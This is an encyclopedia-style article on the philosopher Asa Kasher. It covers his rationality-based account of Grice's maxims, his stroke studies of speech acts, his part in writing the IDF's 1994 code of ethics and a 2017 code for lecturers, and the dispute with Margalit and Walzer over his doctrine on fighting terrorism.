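# Asa Kasher: philosopher of language and author of the Israeli army's code of ethics

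## Education, academic career and the Israel Prize

Asa Kasher (born 1940) is an Israeli philosopher and professor emeritus at Tel Aviv University. Outside philosophy, he is known mainly for leading the writing of "The Spirit of the IDF", the code of ethics that the largely conscript Israel Defense Forces (IDF) issued in 1994. His earlier work was in logic and in pragmatics, the study of how speakers use sentences in context to do and convey things beyond their literal meaning. Around 1990 he moved towards professional ethics, the study of how people ought to act as members of their profession, and he later wrote or helped write codes for many Israeli institutions. Other philosophers have disputed his account of how a democracy may fight terrorism, and in 2026 the army's code became a party-political issue.

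### Training and posts

Kasher began as a mathematician. In 1963 he received a master's degree from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, covering mathematics, applied mathematics and the history and philosophy of science. He wrote his dissertation under Michael Rabin, one of the founders of the theory of computation. He completed a doctorate in philosophy there in 1971 under Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician and early researcher on machine translation. Much of the early work listed in Kasher's *Curriculum Vitae* is close to computing. The first paper (1967), written with Bar-Hillel and the computer scientist Eli Shamir, deals with measures of syntactic complexity, and the next two concern data retrieval and a system for matching names by sound in population registers.

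From 1965 Kasher taught at both Tel Aviv University and Bar-Ilan University. After a year at the University of Texas at Austin, he became senior lecturer in 1972, associate professor in 1975 and full professor in 1979. He kept his second professorship, at Bar-Ilan, until 1990. He held research posts in Berlin, Amsterdam, Bochum and Ghent, and was a frequent visitor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) between 1986 and 1991.

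Tel Aviv University gave Kasher its Horodisch chair in the philosophy of language in 1989. In 1993, while working on the army's code, he moved to the Laura Schwarz-Kipp chair of professional ethics and philosophy of practice. He had been preparing for the change for some years, joining his university's Helsinki Committee (the Israeli name for a board that reviews medical experiments on people) in 1984, the Ministry of Health's in 1985 and the Israel Press Council in 1990. Kasher dates his professorship at the IDF College of Command and General Staff, which trains mid-career officers, to 1980, and he later sat on academic boards of the army's intelligence college and its military academy.

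### Conversation as rational action

*Processing of basic speech acts following localized brain damage* (Soroker, Kasher and colleagues, 2005) divides the study of language into four parts: sound, grammar, meaning and use in context. Pragmatics is the study of use in context, and its best-known theory comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains that Grice separated the meaning of a sentence from other aspects of its use. "He has not been convicted of a crime yet" means only that the man has no conviction so far, but a listener may well gather that the speaker expects one. Grice called such an unstated message a conversational implicature.

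To explain how listeners recover implicatures, Grice proposed a Cooperative Principle, which holds that speakers contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. He placed four groups of maxims under it, set out in the course handout *Grice's System*. Under these maxims, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (Quantity), be truthful and have adequate evidence (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner).

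Kasher's "Conversational maxims and rationality" (1976) is a reply to this theory. It opens with the 1963 inaugural lecture of his teacher, Bar-Hillel, who accused logicians of betraying their original mission by abandoning everyday argument for formal languages. Kasher accepted the maxims but rejected their foundation. He argued that people speak for reasons, so the standards that apply to any choice of means also apply to speech. His later summary in *Rationality and Pragmatics* states that an ideally rational speaker who wants a certain end picks the speech act that, as far as he can tell, attains it most effectively and at the least cost, other things being equal. The principle does not require speaker and listener to share a purpose.

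He then rewrote the maxims as rules for purposive action in general. In *Grice*, the blogger JLS (2010) copied the rules from the 1976 paper; the table gives them in paraphrase.

| Group | Grice's maxim for talk | Kasher's rule for action |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as is required, and no more | Use your means neither more nor less than your end requires |
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | Use your means in the standard way |
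| Relation | Be relevant | Consider the means other people are using, and prefer ways of acting that are likely to help them too |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | Prefer means that lead to your end over means that only make it possible |

Suppose a manager asks an employee whether two reports are ready, and the employee answers that the first one is. The manager concludes that the second is not, although the employee never said so. On Grice's account, the manager assumes that the employee is cooperating, having no reason to think otherwise. If both reports were ready, the answer would give less information than the question called for, so a cooperative employee would leave out the second report only if he could not truthfully say it was ready. The employee knows that the manager can work this out and does nothing to prevent it, so he has conveyed that the second report is not ready.

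Kasher's version assumes that the employee is a rational agent, whose ends and beliefs justify what he does. If his end is to tell the manager how the work stands, "both" would have served it better than "the first", had it been true, and would have taken no more effort. A rational employee who didn't say "both" must therefore have believed it false, so Kasher's version leads to the same conclusion.

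Now suppose the second report is finished but contains bad news that the employee wants to delay. Grice's inference loses its support, because its premise that the employee is cooperating is false. The premise of rationality is still true, because the employee is choosing sensible means to a different end. A manager who suspects that end will not infer that the report is unfinished.

Kasher used the same idea to answer a well-known objection. The anthropologist Elinor Keenan had described a Malagasy community whose members deliberately say less than their listeners seem to need, and the linguist Gerald Gazdar concluded that Grice's maxims are reasonable only relative to a culture. Kasher replied that critics had considered effectiveness but ignored cost. He argued that Malagasy speakers weigh the value of informing others against the commitments that plain statements would bring, and he explained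 apparent clashes between politeness and the maxims in a similar way. This explanation is persuasive where the cost can be identified independently, but if any reluctance to speak counts as evidence of a cost, no community could be a counter-example.

Quantity follows almost directly from the single principle, but Kasher needed intermediate principles and some assumptions about human nature to derive Quality and Manner. He replaced Relation with a rule that the agent should prefer actions that help other people towards their ends. That looks like a modest form of cooperation, and an agent who cares only about reaching his own goal efficiently has no obvious reason to adopt it.

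How far this departs from Grice is debatable. Kasher quotes Grice's description of talking as "a special case or variety of purposive, indeed rational, behavior". Davies (2000) argues that rationality is central throughout Grice's work and that linguists who build on his cooperation principle have misunderstood him. If Davies is right, Kasher took Grice's starting point more seriously than Grice did in his own formulation.

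One prediction distinguishes the rationality account. If the maxims come from general principles of action, similar principles should also apply outside language. In a 1982 paper, Kasher argued that people rely on analogous principles when they interpret paintings.

### Modules of the mind and studies of stroke patients

Kasher returned to the argument about paintings in his later work on the place of pragmatic ability in the mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had distinguished mental modules from central systems. Modules are fast, specialised systems with little access to the rest of what a person knows, while central systems work on any subject and can draw on any belief. In his 1994 chapter *Modular Speech Act Theory*, Kasher denied that pragmatics as a whole is a module and asked which of its components might be.

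Kasher concluded that implicature belongs to a central system, because its principles govern painting as well as speech, and because recognizing irony, for instance, may require any item of background knowledge. He expected basic speech acts, which a person can perform simply by knowing a language, to form a module in his own sense of the term, with an independent domain, principles, processing, brain basis and course of acquisition. These acts are assertion, question, command and perhaps request. Naming a ship is not a basic speech act, since a person can speak perfect English without knowing how people name ships, and he assigned such acts to a central system too.

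Kasher presented the division as a set of hypotheses and tested parts of it with the neuropsychologist Eran Zaidel of UCLA and Nachum Soroker of the Loewenstein Rehabilitation Hospital in Israel. For the study of basic speech acts, Soroker and colleagues recruited 27 people with right-hemisphere damage after a first stroke, 31 with left-hemisphere damage, and 21 healthy people matched for age, sex and education. About eleven weeks after the stroke, the team tested patients through staged dialogues and role play, with 55 items on questions, 48 on assertions and 36 each on requests and commands. The tasks progressed from recognising the type of speech act to producing one. The team also used brain scans to measure how much of each region the stroke had destroyed.

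Both groups of patients did worse than the healthy group, and those with left-sided damage did worse than those with right-sided damage (p = .007). These results went against a common view at the time that the right hemisphere played the leading part in pragmatics. The degrees of freedom in the published tests imply that the comparison included 23 right-damaged patients, 20 left-damaged patients and 19 controls, fewer people than the recruitment figures suggest.

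In the left hemisphere, poor performance on each speech act was associated with damage to different areas: the inferior frontal region for assertions, a wider frontal area for questions, frontal and temporal areas for requests, and temporal and parietal areas for commands. In the right hemisphere, only poor performance on requests was associated with damage to particular areas. Soroker and colleagues concluded that assertion, question and command have mutually independent mechanisms, but that request does not.

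These results give Kasher's hypothesis some support, though less than the tidy map suggests. The team tested many correlations, each at a significance threshold of .05, so a few may be due to chance. Of the 31 patients with left-hemisphere damage, 29 had language problems, and the group's speech-act scores correlated with almost every part of a standard aphasia test. Soroker and colleagues suggest that aphasia tests presuppose a command of speech acts, but it is at least as likely that aphasia lowered both sets of scores. Better evidence comes from patients with right-hemisphere damage but no aphasia, who also had trouble with speech acts although their grammar and vocabulary were relatively intact.

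*Effects of right- and left-hemisphere damage on understanding conversational implicatures* (Kasher and four co-authors, 1999) reported a parallel test of implicature. Patients had to find and resolve the oddity in two-sentence exchanges that make poor sense if taken literally, or in similarly puzzling pictures, such as a René Magritte painting. Both patient groups were impaired, and their scores were only weakly related to the amount of damage in the main language area or its counterpart on the right. A central system might well produce this pattern. But problems with implicature and basic speech acts tended to occur together more in left-damaged patients than in right-damaged ones, which fits less well with a clean separation between the two.

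These papers are probably not independent of one another, since their group sizes match. The sizes also match those in *Differential Effects of Right- and Left-Hemisphere Damage on Understanding Sarcasm and Metaphor* (Giora, Zaidel and colleagues, 2000), which Kasher co-wrote. More recent work has left the matter open. The pilot study *Pragmatic Communication Deficit and Functional Outcome* (2024) found little overall difference between patients with left- and right-hemisphere damage. The only significant difference was in interpreting speech acts, where patients with left-hemisphere damage again did worse, and the researchers attributed this to the language demands of the task.

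### *Philosophia*

Kasher founded the journal *Philosophia*, subtitled "Philosophical Quarterly of Israel", with the logician Alex Blum of Bar-Ilan University, and the first volume appeared in 1971. The university credits Blum as co-editor of volumes one to five. Kasher stayed with the journal for half a century. Its international consulting editors included Donald Davidson, Saul Kripke and P. F. Strawson.

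On 1 January 2022, in Kasher's last year as editor, the journal published online an article on the causes of "Jewish influence" by Kevin MacDonald, a retired psychologist whom critics describe as an antisemitic conspiracy theorist. According to *Philosophy Journal Hosts Debate on "Jewish Influence"* (2022), on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Kasher said when asked that referees had read the paper but that publishing it was "a mistake", and that he had not known the background of the debate. The associate editor, Moti Mizrahi, resigned. Kasher retracted the article, effective 3 June, after a new review found that it lacked a consistent method and was poorly sourced. Mitchell Green of the University of Connecticut took over as editor-in-chief on 1 August.

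### Books, prizes and present positions

Kasher's books moved through the same subjects as his academic chairs. He edited *Language in Focus* (1976), which includes his paper on Grice, and wrote *Philosophical Linguistics* (1977) with Shalom Lappin. He also edited *The Chomskyan Turn* (1991) and a six-volume collection on pragmatics. From the mid-1990s he wrote mostly in Hebrew for a wider public: *Military Ethics* (1996), *Spirit of Man* (2000), *A Little Book on the Meaning of Life* (2002) and *Judaism and Idolatry* (2004). He won the Yitzhak Sadeh Prize for military literature in 1997 for *Military Ethics*.

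In 2000 he received the Israel Prize, which the state has awarded since 1953, in the field of philosophy. According to Caltech (2022), committees of judges recommend winners in each field to the Minister of Education. Accounts of what Kasher's prize honoured vary. The Jewish Review of Books' *Asa Kasher* mentions his contributions to philosophy, while JCFA's *Prof. Asa Kasher*, published by a Jerusalem research institute, cites "philosophy and ethics". INSS's *Asa Kasher*, a profile published by the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, attributes the prize to 450 papers and ethical documents in professional ethics, organisational ethics, the foundations of democracy and other areas. That total probably includes work from after 2000.

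One sentence of the judges' reasons survives as the epigraph to *What Makes Asa Kasher Possible?*, a Hebrew essay in which the philosopher Anat Matar attacks Kasher as a philosopher in the service of the establishment. The judges, Avi Sagi, Aaron Ben-Ze'ev and Avital Wohlman, place him in a "rare breed" of philosophers who, like Socrates, could pursue their inquiries in the city's marketplace. They evidently valued his public work, which by then was largely in ethics. It is unclear from a single sentence picked by an opponent how much weight they gave to his papers on language, so the safest description of the award is the official one, a prize for philosophy.

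Matar also proposes a link between Kasher's philosophy of language and his work on military ethics. Kasher held that using language means acting within institutions whose rules fix the point of an act, the means for it, who may perform it and what it produces. In her view, this picture allows a philosopher to pose as a kind of super-jurist who writes down rules that everyone supposedly knows already, and the ethical code follows naturally from it. The four kinds of rule do appear in his theory of speech acts. But sharing a form with that theory does not determine what a code should contain, and Matar mostly objects to his defence of the army's conduct.

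Kasher kept teaching after he gave up his regular chair. In 2013 Shalem College's *Israel Prize Winner Asa Kasher to Teach Philosophy* announced that he would teach introductory philosophy to the new Jerusalem college's first class. According to JCFA, he is now professor emeritus of philosophy at Tel Aviv University and emeritus holder of the Schwarz-Kipp chair, which he took up in 1993. INSS calls him both "Senior Research Guest" and "Senior Researcher (Emeritus)" on the same page, and he takes part in a research programme there on the military and society.

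## Writing the army's code of 1994 and codes for other professions

Kasher advised educational counsellors on a code of ethics in 1987 and social workers in 1988, several years before he held a chair in the subject. His theory of what such a code should do came later, in *Military Ethics* and in two papers, "Public Trust in a Military Force" (2003) and "Professional Ethics and Collective Professional Autonomy" (2005).

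### What a code of ethics is for

Kasher starts from what it takes to be a professional. A professional has systematic knowledge, applies it proficiently and keeps improving both his knowledge and his skill. He can justify his particular actions, and he understands what his profession is for. An engineer, for example, should be able to calculate the load on a bridge, explain to the client why the design has a safety margin, and say why a society leaves such decisions to engineers.

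The values of a profession follow from understanding it well. Eastwood's doctoral thesis, *The ethics of Israeli militarism* (2015), draws on interviews with Kasher and other drafters of the army's code. It quotes Kasher rejecting the usual picture of professional ethics as a list of things members must and must not do. He wanted a code to express a general idea of professionalism, a conception of the particular profession, and the demands of the society around it, above all the basic norms of democracy. Two armies could therefore have the same skills but different professional ethics, if one served a democracy and the other a dictator.

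A code in this sense differs from laws, orders and general morality. The army's code of 1994 had no legal force and no means of enforcement, as Eastwood points out. According to a summary of one of Kasher's articles on the INSS website, values guide soldiers in any circumstances, while orders and rules of engagement cover a certain kind of mission at a specific time and place. General morality applies to everyone, but a code adds duties that people have only because of their role. Under the 1994 code, soldiers have a duty to risk their lives for a mission and to keep their political opinions to themselves, which people in general do not.

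Kasher told Eastwood that every organisation has norms, but that unwritten ones vary from person to person and some people get them wrong. Even if good professionals already understand the values, a written code gives everyone the same version and lets the organisation show why a "marginal" view is mistaken. His paper on public trust suggests another reason to write them down: an army in a democracy needs the public to presume that it works properly, both ethically and effectively. Kasher also argued there that outside commissions of inquiry, which governments sometimes appoint after a military failure, are a counterproductive way to build such trust. This is harder to accept, because without outside scrutiny the public has little except the army's word to rely on.

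He also thought a code should ask only for what people can do. He called its values a "practical ideal", meaning that any normal person in a standard professional situation who knows the right decision and wants to carry it out can do so.

The theory fits conscripts awkwardly. Many Israelis thought of the IDF as a "people's army" rather than a profession, and most of its soldiers had not chosen the work. Kasher's definition of a profession can still cover them, since it concerns how people do a job and not how they came to it. But a nineteen-year-old in his first year has had little time to gain the understanding from which the values are meant to follow, so he receives the code as instruction before he has that understanding.

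### How the army came to have a code

Israeli soldiers had shared norms long before 1994. The best known is purity of arms, the idea that a fighter uses only as much force as he must and does not use his weapon to harm innocent people. Palquest's *Israeli Military* traces it to the 1930s but says it is unclear whether it was ever written down. According to a 2026 review of the code's history in The Jerusalem Post, it developed in the Haganah, the main Jewish militia before statehood, and in its strike force, the Palmach. According to JISS, a Jerusalem security institute, the army also relied for decades on ten basic values, often called its "Ten Commandments". JISS published an article criticizing the codes that replaced them.

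The Jerusalem Post attributes the demand for a code to the First Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987. Soldiers faced stone-throwers and armed men without uniforms in crowded civilian areas, and doctrine for fighting other armies gave their commanders too little guidance. Eastwood considers money and recruitment more important. Defence spending fell from 25 to 13 per cent of national output in the decade to 1995, the secular middle class was losing interest in combat service, and the chief of staff, Ehud Barak, wanted a smaller and more professional army. In Eastwood's view, the code was meant to motivate soldiers and had nothing to do with reducing civilian casualties.

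That last claim goes too far. *The Spirit of the IDF* (Hauser, 1997), a hostile essay by an instructor at the army's own leadership institute, quotes two official aims. One was to give soldiers a moral basis for their conduct in place of coercion and the struggle for survival, which supports Eastwood. The other was to reduce incidents in which troops broke the army's norms. The army had spent several years policing an uprising, so many of these incidents would have involved civilians.

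Major General Ilan Biran returned in 1991 from a year with the US Marine Corps and recommended a code like theirs. Barak liked the idea, and after a feasibility review the work went to a four-member committee of Kasher and the army's head of personnel, chief education officer and judge advocate general (its senior lawyer). They wrote at least three drafts and showed them to the General Staff and to officers at several levels. Kasher also showed them to some academic colleagues. Hauser complained, with some reason, that a document affecting most Israeli families should have involved a wider group of civilians.

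One early draft included "love of the land" as a value, but the committee later dropped it. The manual for officers explained that a code should contain behaviour that the army can demand in practice, and that "it is impossible to obligate people to love". This reasoning follows Kasher's notion of a practical ideal. Hauser objected that the code still demanded loyalty and camaraderie, which are also feelings. The objection loses some force because the code defines both largely through action, such as defending the state and coming to a comrade's aid.

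Prime Minister Rabin gave his Nobel lecture in Oslo on 10 December 1994, according to *Yitzhak Rabin*, a page on the Nobel Prize website. The code was still unfinished. In *Remarks by Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin on Receiving the Nobel Prize*, he told his audience that an army commission would finish it "in the coming days", and he read out the passage on human life. Kasher had given Rabin's advisers an extract months before. The General Staff approved the code in December, and the army distributed it to all units on the 26th. Barak and Rabin both approved it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Editor's Notes*, an interview with Kasher.

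### Who wrote it

Accounts of Kasher's part differ, even where they come from Kasher himself.

| Account | When the work took place | Who led it |
|---|---|---|
| Kasher's CV | 1991–94 | Kasher, as head of a "Military Ethics Committee" in the personnel division from 1992 |
| Eastwood, from an interview with Kasher | Proposal in 1991, committee from 1992 to 1994 | General Yoram Yair, the head of personnel, while Kasher did most of the drafting |
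| Hauser | A year of deliberation before approval | Kasher, as chairman of the four |
| The Jerusalem Post interview | Finished in 1994 | Kasher, as head of a team of generals |
| The Jerusalem Post in 2026 | 1994 | Barak, who called in Kasher |

According to another common version, Yair led a committee that the army set up only in 1994. That date and the similar one in the newspaper's 2026 account are probably wrong. Kasher's CV and his interview with Eastwood both date the committee's start to 1992, and three drafts, consultation across the ranks and a year of deliberation do not fit easily into the months before December. People may have mistaken the year of publication for the year the work began.

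It is harder to tell who led. Yair was a general and commanded the division the committee belonged to, so he may have been responsible for the project while Kasher ran the discussions and wrote the text. This would reconcile the accounts, though none of them describes such an arrangement.

Kasher was the code's principal author in the sense that he drafted most of the words. The General Staff simplified the more cumbersome language, chose the title and moved one value to the top of the list. Much of the content was older than the committee, and a code binds an army only because its commanders adopt it. The Jerusalem Post's interviewer wrote that Kasher "co-authored" the code, which is a fair description.

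Later writers have also confused the versions. The Forward's *In Wartime Who Comes First Soldiers or Civilians* treats "The Spirit of the IDF" as a new name for the 2000–01 revision, but the 1994 document already had that title.

### What the 1994 text says

The code has a preface, eleven values and thirty-four principles that are more detailed than the values. The list of values begins with pursuit of the mission, responsibility, integrity, personal example, human life and purity of arms, and continues with professionalism, discipline, loyalty, representation and camaraderie. The order follows the Hebrew alphabet, except that the General Staff put pursuit of the mission first. "Representation" means that a soldier holds military power only as an agent of the army and may use it only within his orders and authority.

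Under the value of human life, the soldier must "do his utmost to preserve human life" and may endanger himself and his comrades "only to the extent necessary for implementation of the mission". Under the value of purity of arms, he must use his weapon and power to defeat the enemy "only to the degree required" and must show restraint to "prevent unnecessary harm to human life, body, honor and property". A longer explanation extends this protection to troops as well as civilians, "especially the defenseless", in both war and peacetime.

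The 2001 revision added to the 1994 wording the flat ban on using force against non-combatants and prisoners that people now associate with purity of arms. Two philosophers who worked on the revision criticised the original in interviews with Eastwood. Moshe Halbertal called it "misleading" and Avi Sagi called it "simply dangerous". They thought it blurred the line between soldiers and civilians, because it told soldiers to avoid unnecessary harm to either without saying that civilians are never a legitimate target.

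Kasher replied that the detailed principles supplied what was missing. Principles 21 and 22 require soldiers to obey the laws of war, in letter and spirit, and those laws protect civilians from deliberate attack. He added that his version was stricter than the law in one respect, because it allowed no more force than necessary even against enemy soldiers.

The reply is correct about the document as a whole. But Kasher wanted a code to make explicit what good professionals understand, and this code's eleven values omitted perhaps the most important distinction in a soldier's work, which the document included only by cross-reference.

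### Searching a house

The Jerusalem Post's 2026 article gives a case that shows how much the code settles. Soldiers have orders to search a house for a suspected terrorist and hidden weapons. Women, children and a sick, bedridden old man are inside. The soldiers must decide whether to move him at once so that they can search thoroughly, or go slowly for his sake and perhaps put themselves in danger.

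The 1994 text settles much of how the soldiers must act. Pursuit of the mission means they may not give up the search because it is unpleasant. Purity of arms protects honour and property as well as life, so they may not humiliate the family or smash furniture they have no need to move. Principle 17 requires respect for the privacy of another person's body, which applies to how they handle the old man. Principle 23 requires fairness and restraint towards civilians in areas under the army's control. If a soldier injures someone, integrity obliges him to report it accurately, and principle 15 forbids him to conceal it.

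The preface also makes the duty to carry out the mission and win the war "the compass" for balancing values that conflict. If the soldiers have good reason to think that weapons are under the bed, they must move the old man and search there, though his comfort can affect how they move him.

The code does not specify how good the reason must be, how long the soldiers may wait for a relative to help lift him, or how much extra danger they should accept to spare him pain. Under Principle 4, a soldier should be ready to endanger his life when he meets the enemy and do everything possible to protect it in any other activity, but the soldiers cannot tell which situation they are in until they have finished searching.

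Kasher expected gaps of this kind. He distinguished professional judgement, which weighs a situation with the help of practical rules, from a soldier's private struggle with his conscience. He thought that struggle might lead to the right answer but had no professional or moral value in itself. The detailed principles were meant to inform judgement, and he thought proper judgement was impossible without them. Some of those who revised the code thought the principles hindered it. Sagi compared using the code to giving a computer data and receiving the right answer, and Colonel Yaakov Castel, who convened the revision committee, said it made commanders into automatons "to a certain extent". Kasher told Eastwood that he did not believe every dilemma had a single correct answer. The house search supports him, since two careful commanders could follow all thirty-four principles and still treat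 the old man differently.

In 2026 a senior officer told The Jerusalem Post, which had asked him about the case, that the army does not prescribe one method for entering a house. He said it teaches soldiers the values behind the mission, drills them in simulations and films the results so that they can study their mistakes. He added that disrespect causes chaos and noise, which harm the mission. That is sensible advice for most searches, but it does not cover those in which decency and efficiency conflict.

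### Codes for civilians

Kasher's CV names five codes and mentions about twenty more. His part in them varied. For the educational counsellors' and the social workers' union's codes, he was a consultant rather than the author. He began working with the police in 1993 and published a paper on police ethics in 1995. From 2003 to 2005 he worked with Bank Leumi, one of Israel's largest banks. INSS lists the police and the Ministry of Defense among the bodies whose codes he "wrote or participated in writing", without specifying his share.

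In 2004 the Speaker of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, appointed Kasher to a public committee on the ethics of Knesset members. Yitzhak Zamir, a retired Supreme Court justice, chaired it. Meir Shamgar, a former president of the court, led a similar effort to write rules for government ministers. INSS says Kasher served on two committees under Shamgar, and this was probably one of them.

He had more authority in some lesser-known posts. From 2003 he headed a committee on the ethics of commercials for the regulator of commercial broadcasting, and another on financial websites for the Israel Securities Authority. From 2000 he headed an inter-university committee on academic ethics, so he already had experience with the subject when a minister asked him to write a code for lecturers.

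### The 2017 code for university lecturers

Naftali Bennett, the education minister and leader of a right-wing religious party, wanted rules on political speech in universities and colleges. The right had long complained that left-wing lecturers used their classes to promote their views. Kasher's draft of the rules became public in June 2017 and immediately caused a row.

The draft barred lecturers from political activity in class. This covered supporting or opposing a party or politician, and taking sides in a public controversy clearly linked to party politics, unless the subject of the course required it. It also barred them from calling for an academic boycott of Israel and proposed that each institution have a unit to deal with political activity on campus.

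Much of Kasher's code for lecturers resembles the army's code. Under Principle 11 of the 1994 text, soldiers are not to express personal opinions on matters outside their responsibility and professional skill, and "certainly not" on political questions under public debate. Principle 12 forbids them to use their professional status for aims beyond their authority. Kasher applied the same idea to lecturers, who have a captive audience because of their job and may use it only for the purposes of that job.

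The university heads rejected the draft. They argued that it took away the institutions' freedom to set rules of conduct for their own staff and so fundamentally damaged academic freedom. Other academics feared that the kind of unit Kasher proposed would encourage students to inform on their teachers. Kasher replied that academic freedom protects research and teaching in a lecturer's field, but not campaigning in class.

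He had a reasonable case against a mathematics lecturer spending ten minutes on the coming election, since the students came for something else and some may fear for their marks if they disagree. The rule is much harder to apply in a course on constitutional law or the history of the conflict, where the parties dispute the material itself. The exception for relevant subjects helps, but someone still has to decide what is relevant, and a lecturer who expects a complaint may avoid the topic. The ban on boycott calls is difficult to defend on the same grounds, because it also covers what academics say as citizens outside the classroom.

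Kasher's theory of professions gives some support to each side. He argued in his 2005 paper that a profession's autonomy is much narrower than it appears, since the norms of a democratic society limit what its members may decide for themselves. Universities therefore cannot claim that their rules concern only them. But he also held that a code's values come from the profession's understanding of itself. The General Staff had adopted the army's code as its own, while the lecturers' code came from a minister, and the people who ran the universities rejected it. They could fairly answer that it did not express their understanding of their work.

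In March 2018 the Council for Higher Education, the state regulator that the education minister chairs, approved a shorter set of principles in place of Kasher's full text. The council kept the ban on party propaganda in class and told universities and colleges to write the principles into their own regulations.

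## Whose lives come first: Kasher's rules for fighting terrorism and their critics

Kasher's most disputed work is a set of rules for a democracy fighting terrorists who live among other people. He wrote it with Amos Yadlin, a general who later headed Israel's military intelligence. In JCFA's *Ethical Dilemmas in Fighting Terrorism* (2004), Yadlin recalls that Kasher joined him on an ethics committee when the army updated its doctrine in 2003, during the Second Intifada and its suicide bombings. Their full account, "Military Ethics of Fighting Terror: An Israeli Perspective", appeared in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2005.

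### The ranking of duties

Kasher and Yadlin begin with the state's duty to defend its citizens while respecting everyone's human dignity. They set five conditions for a military act against terrorism. It must serve to defend citizens. Every alternative, even doing nothing, must leave citizens, including soldiers, in greater danger. The army must minimise harm to people who are not directly involved, and weigh that harm against the protection the act provides. Finally, the justification must hold for any other state in a similar situation.

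They then rank the people whose lives the army should try to spare, starting with the strongest duty:

1. the state's own citizens who are not fighting
2. outsiders who have no part in terrorism and live under the state's effective control
3. the state's own soldiers in combat
4. outsiders who have no part in terrorism and do not live under its effective control
5. outsiders indirectly involved in terrorism
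6. outsiders directly involved in terrorism, whom the army may injure or kill as required

Effective control is a state's actual power over a territory. Direct involvement covers the bomber, the driver, the person who lends crucial money and the leader who decides on a policy of attacks. A preacher who praises past bombers is only indirectly involved.

Most of the controversy concerns the soldiers' place above the fourth group. In a town that Israel effectively controls, its soldiers should accept danger to spare a shopkeeper who has nothing to do with terrorism, but in a town it does not control, the soldiers' lives come first. Kasher and Yadlin add that the ranking applies only if the state did not create the situation in which terrorists live among other people, and a foreign power is directly responsible for it.

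The army never officially adopted the doctrine, though three chiefs of staff voiced support for it. Critics have still treated it as official. *The Most Moral Army in the World*, an essay on the army and the war in Gaza, describes it as a new code but notes that the text is not on the army's website. Kasher added to the confusion in a footnote to *Operation Cast Lead and the Ethics of Just War* (Kasher, 2009), where he listed a "military code of ethics for fighting terrorism" beside "The Spirit of the IDF" as one of the most important Israeli codes.

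The doctrine's influence is harder to establish than its status. In 2011 an interviewer for The Jerusalem Post credited Kasher with prompting the army to give more weight to its soldiers' safety. Kasher agreed that the approach had changed since the 2002 fighting in Jenin, where 13 soldiers died in an ambush, and he called the earlier willingness to endanger soldiers "primitive". But those deaths gave the army a reason to change its methods even without Kasher's doctrine.

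### The neighbour who stays

Kasher's argument rests on what he calls the soldier's question: what justifies sending me into danger, and what are you doing to protect me there? He says the state owes "a very, very good answer" to a conscript, who is a citizen in uniform it has taken from his home. For military service in general, the answer is that the state has no other way to protect its citizens. Kasher thinks the state needs an equally strong reason for each further danger it sends the soldier into.

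In his main example, terrorists are attacking Israel from a house in Gaza. The army drops leaflets, telephones the residents and fires a loud, non-lethal round at the roof. Most people leave, but one neighbour stays after five warnings. The army can now fire at the house, or first send soldiers in to bring him out.

Kasher firmly opposes sending the soldiers in. He argues that stopping the attack justifies the danger they already face, but the search would add danger for a different purpose, and he knows of no good reason to give a soldier for that. The neighbour chose to stay and so "took the danger upon himself". The army should still try to avoid hurting him when it can do so without endangering its own men, and the expected harm must be proportionate to the military benefit.

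The neighbour might instead be bedridden. Kasher recognised that people who cannot leave are a separate problem, and he mentioned sending ambulances for them. But soldiers outside a silent house can't tell whether the person inside is stubborn or ill, and his ranking places everyone in the fourth group, including infants, below the soldiers either way. In his 2009 essay, Kasher concluded that once the army has exhausted its other efforts to separate terrorists from their neighbours, the state is "forbidden" to endanger soldiers in further attempts. The doctrine has to be defensible without the five warnings that make his example easier to accept.

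Kasher has considered a case in which nobody chose to stay, where terrorists put twenty children on the roof of every house from which they fire. He would return fire at the first house, knowing that some of the children would die, and hope that the terrorists then cleared the other roofs. If they did not, he would continue, because otherwise the state could no longer defend its citizens. He called this tragic and insisted that an army with time or another method must use it.

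### The captured kibbutz

The best-known reply came from the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit and the American political theorist Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is a standard work on the ethics of war. In *Israel: Civilians & Combatants* (Margalit and Walzer, 2009), they imagine that fighters from the Lebanese militia Hezbollah have captured Manara, an Israeli kibbutz, and mixed with the civilians there.

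If those civilians are Israelis, the army will try hard not to kill them, and its soldiers will take risks to avoid it. Margalit and Walzer conclude that the soldiers owe foreign civilians in the same position equal care, because the fighters are just as dangerous and the civilians just as harmless. *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality* (2014) explains that Margalit and Walzer would let Israel cause no more harm to other civilians than it would accept among its own captured citizens.

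Their reasoning draws on Walzer's version of double effect, an old doctrine that can permit an attack on a military target even if the attacker foresees civilian deaths, provided the attacker does not intend those deaths and they are not disproportionate to the value of the target. Walzer thought the doctrine too lenient. He required soldiers to aim to avoid civilian deaths and to take steps to protect civilians, even at some risk to themselves.

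Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books in June 2009. They denied holding that "our" soldiers always come before "their" civilians, and called the kibbutz example a straw man. In their view, Israel has effective control of Manara and is responsible for everyone there, so every version of the case calls for police action, in which no collateral damage is legitimate. They accepted that soldiers must take on burdens to spare civilians, but argued that these need not include risking their lives. In Cast Lead, for instance, the army had made more than 150,000 warning calls. They also objected that treating foreign civilians like citizens would rule out all collateral damage and so encourage terrorists to hide among civilians.

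Margalit and Walzer answered that an army does not control a place it is attacking, because if it did, it would not need to attack. On warnings, they pointed to Vietnam, where American forces told villagers to leave "free fire zones" and some always stayed because they were ill, were caring for relatives, feared looters or had nowhere to go. An army that takes its duty seriously has to find out who is still there, and that will probably put soldiers at risk.

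In 2009 Margalit and Walzer had the stronger argument about Manara. Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, later defined effective control as established authority and the ability to use it, through battle if necessary. Under this definition Israel can keep control of a kibbutz while fighting to recover it. But Israel's army can also impose its will by force in much of Gaza, so the two places differ mainly in whether Israel has established authority there. How much danger a soldier should accept to protect a child then depends on who governs the child's town, which seems a poor reason to take less care.

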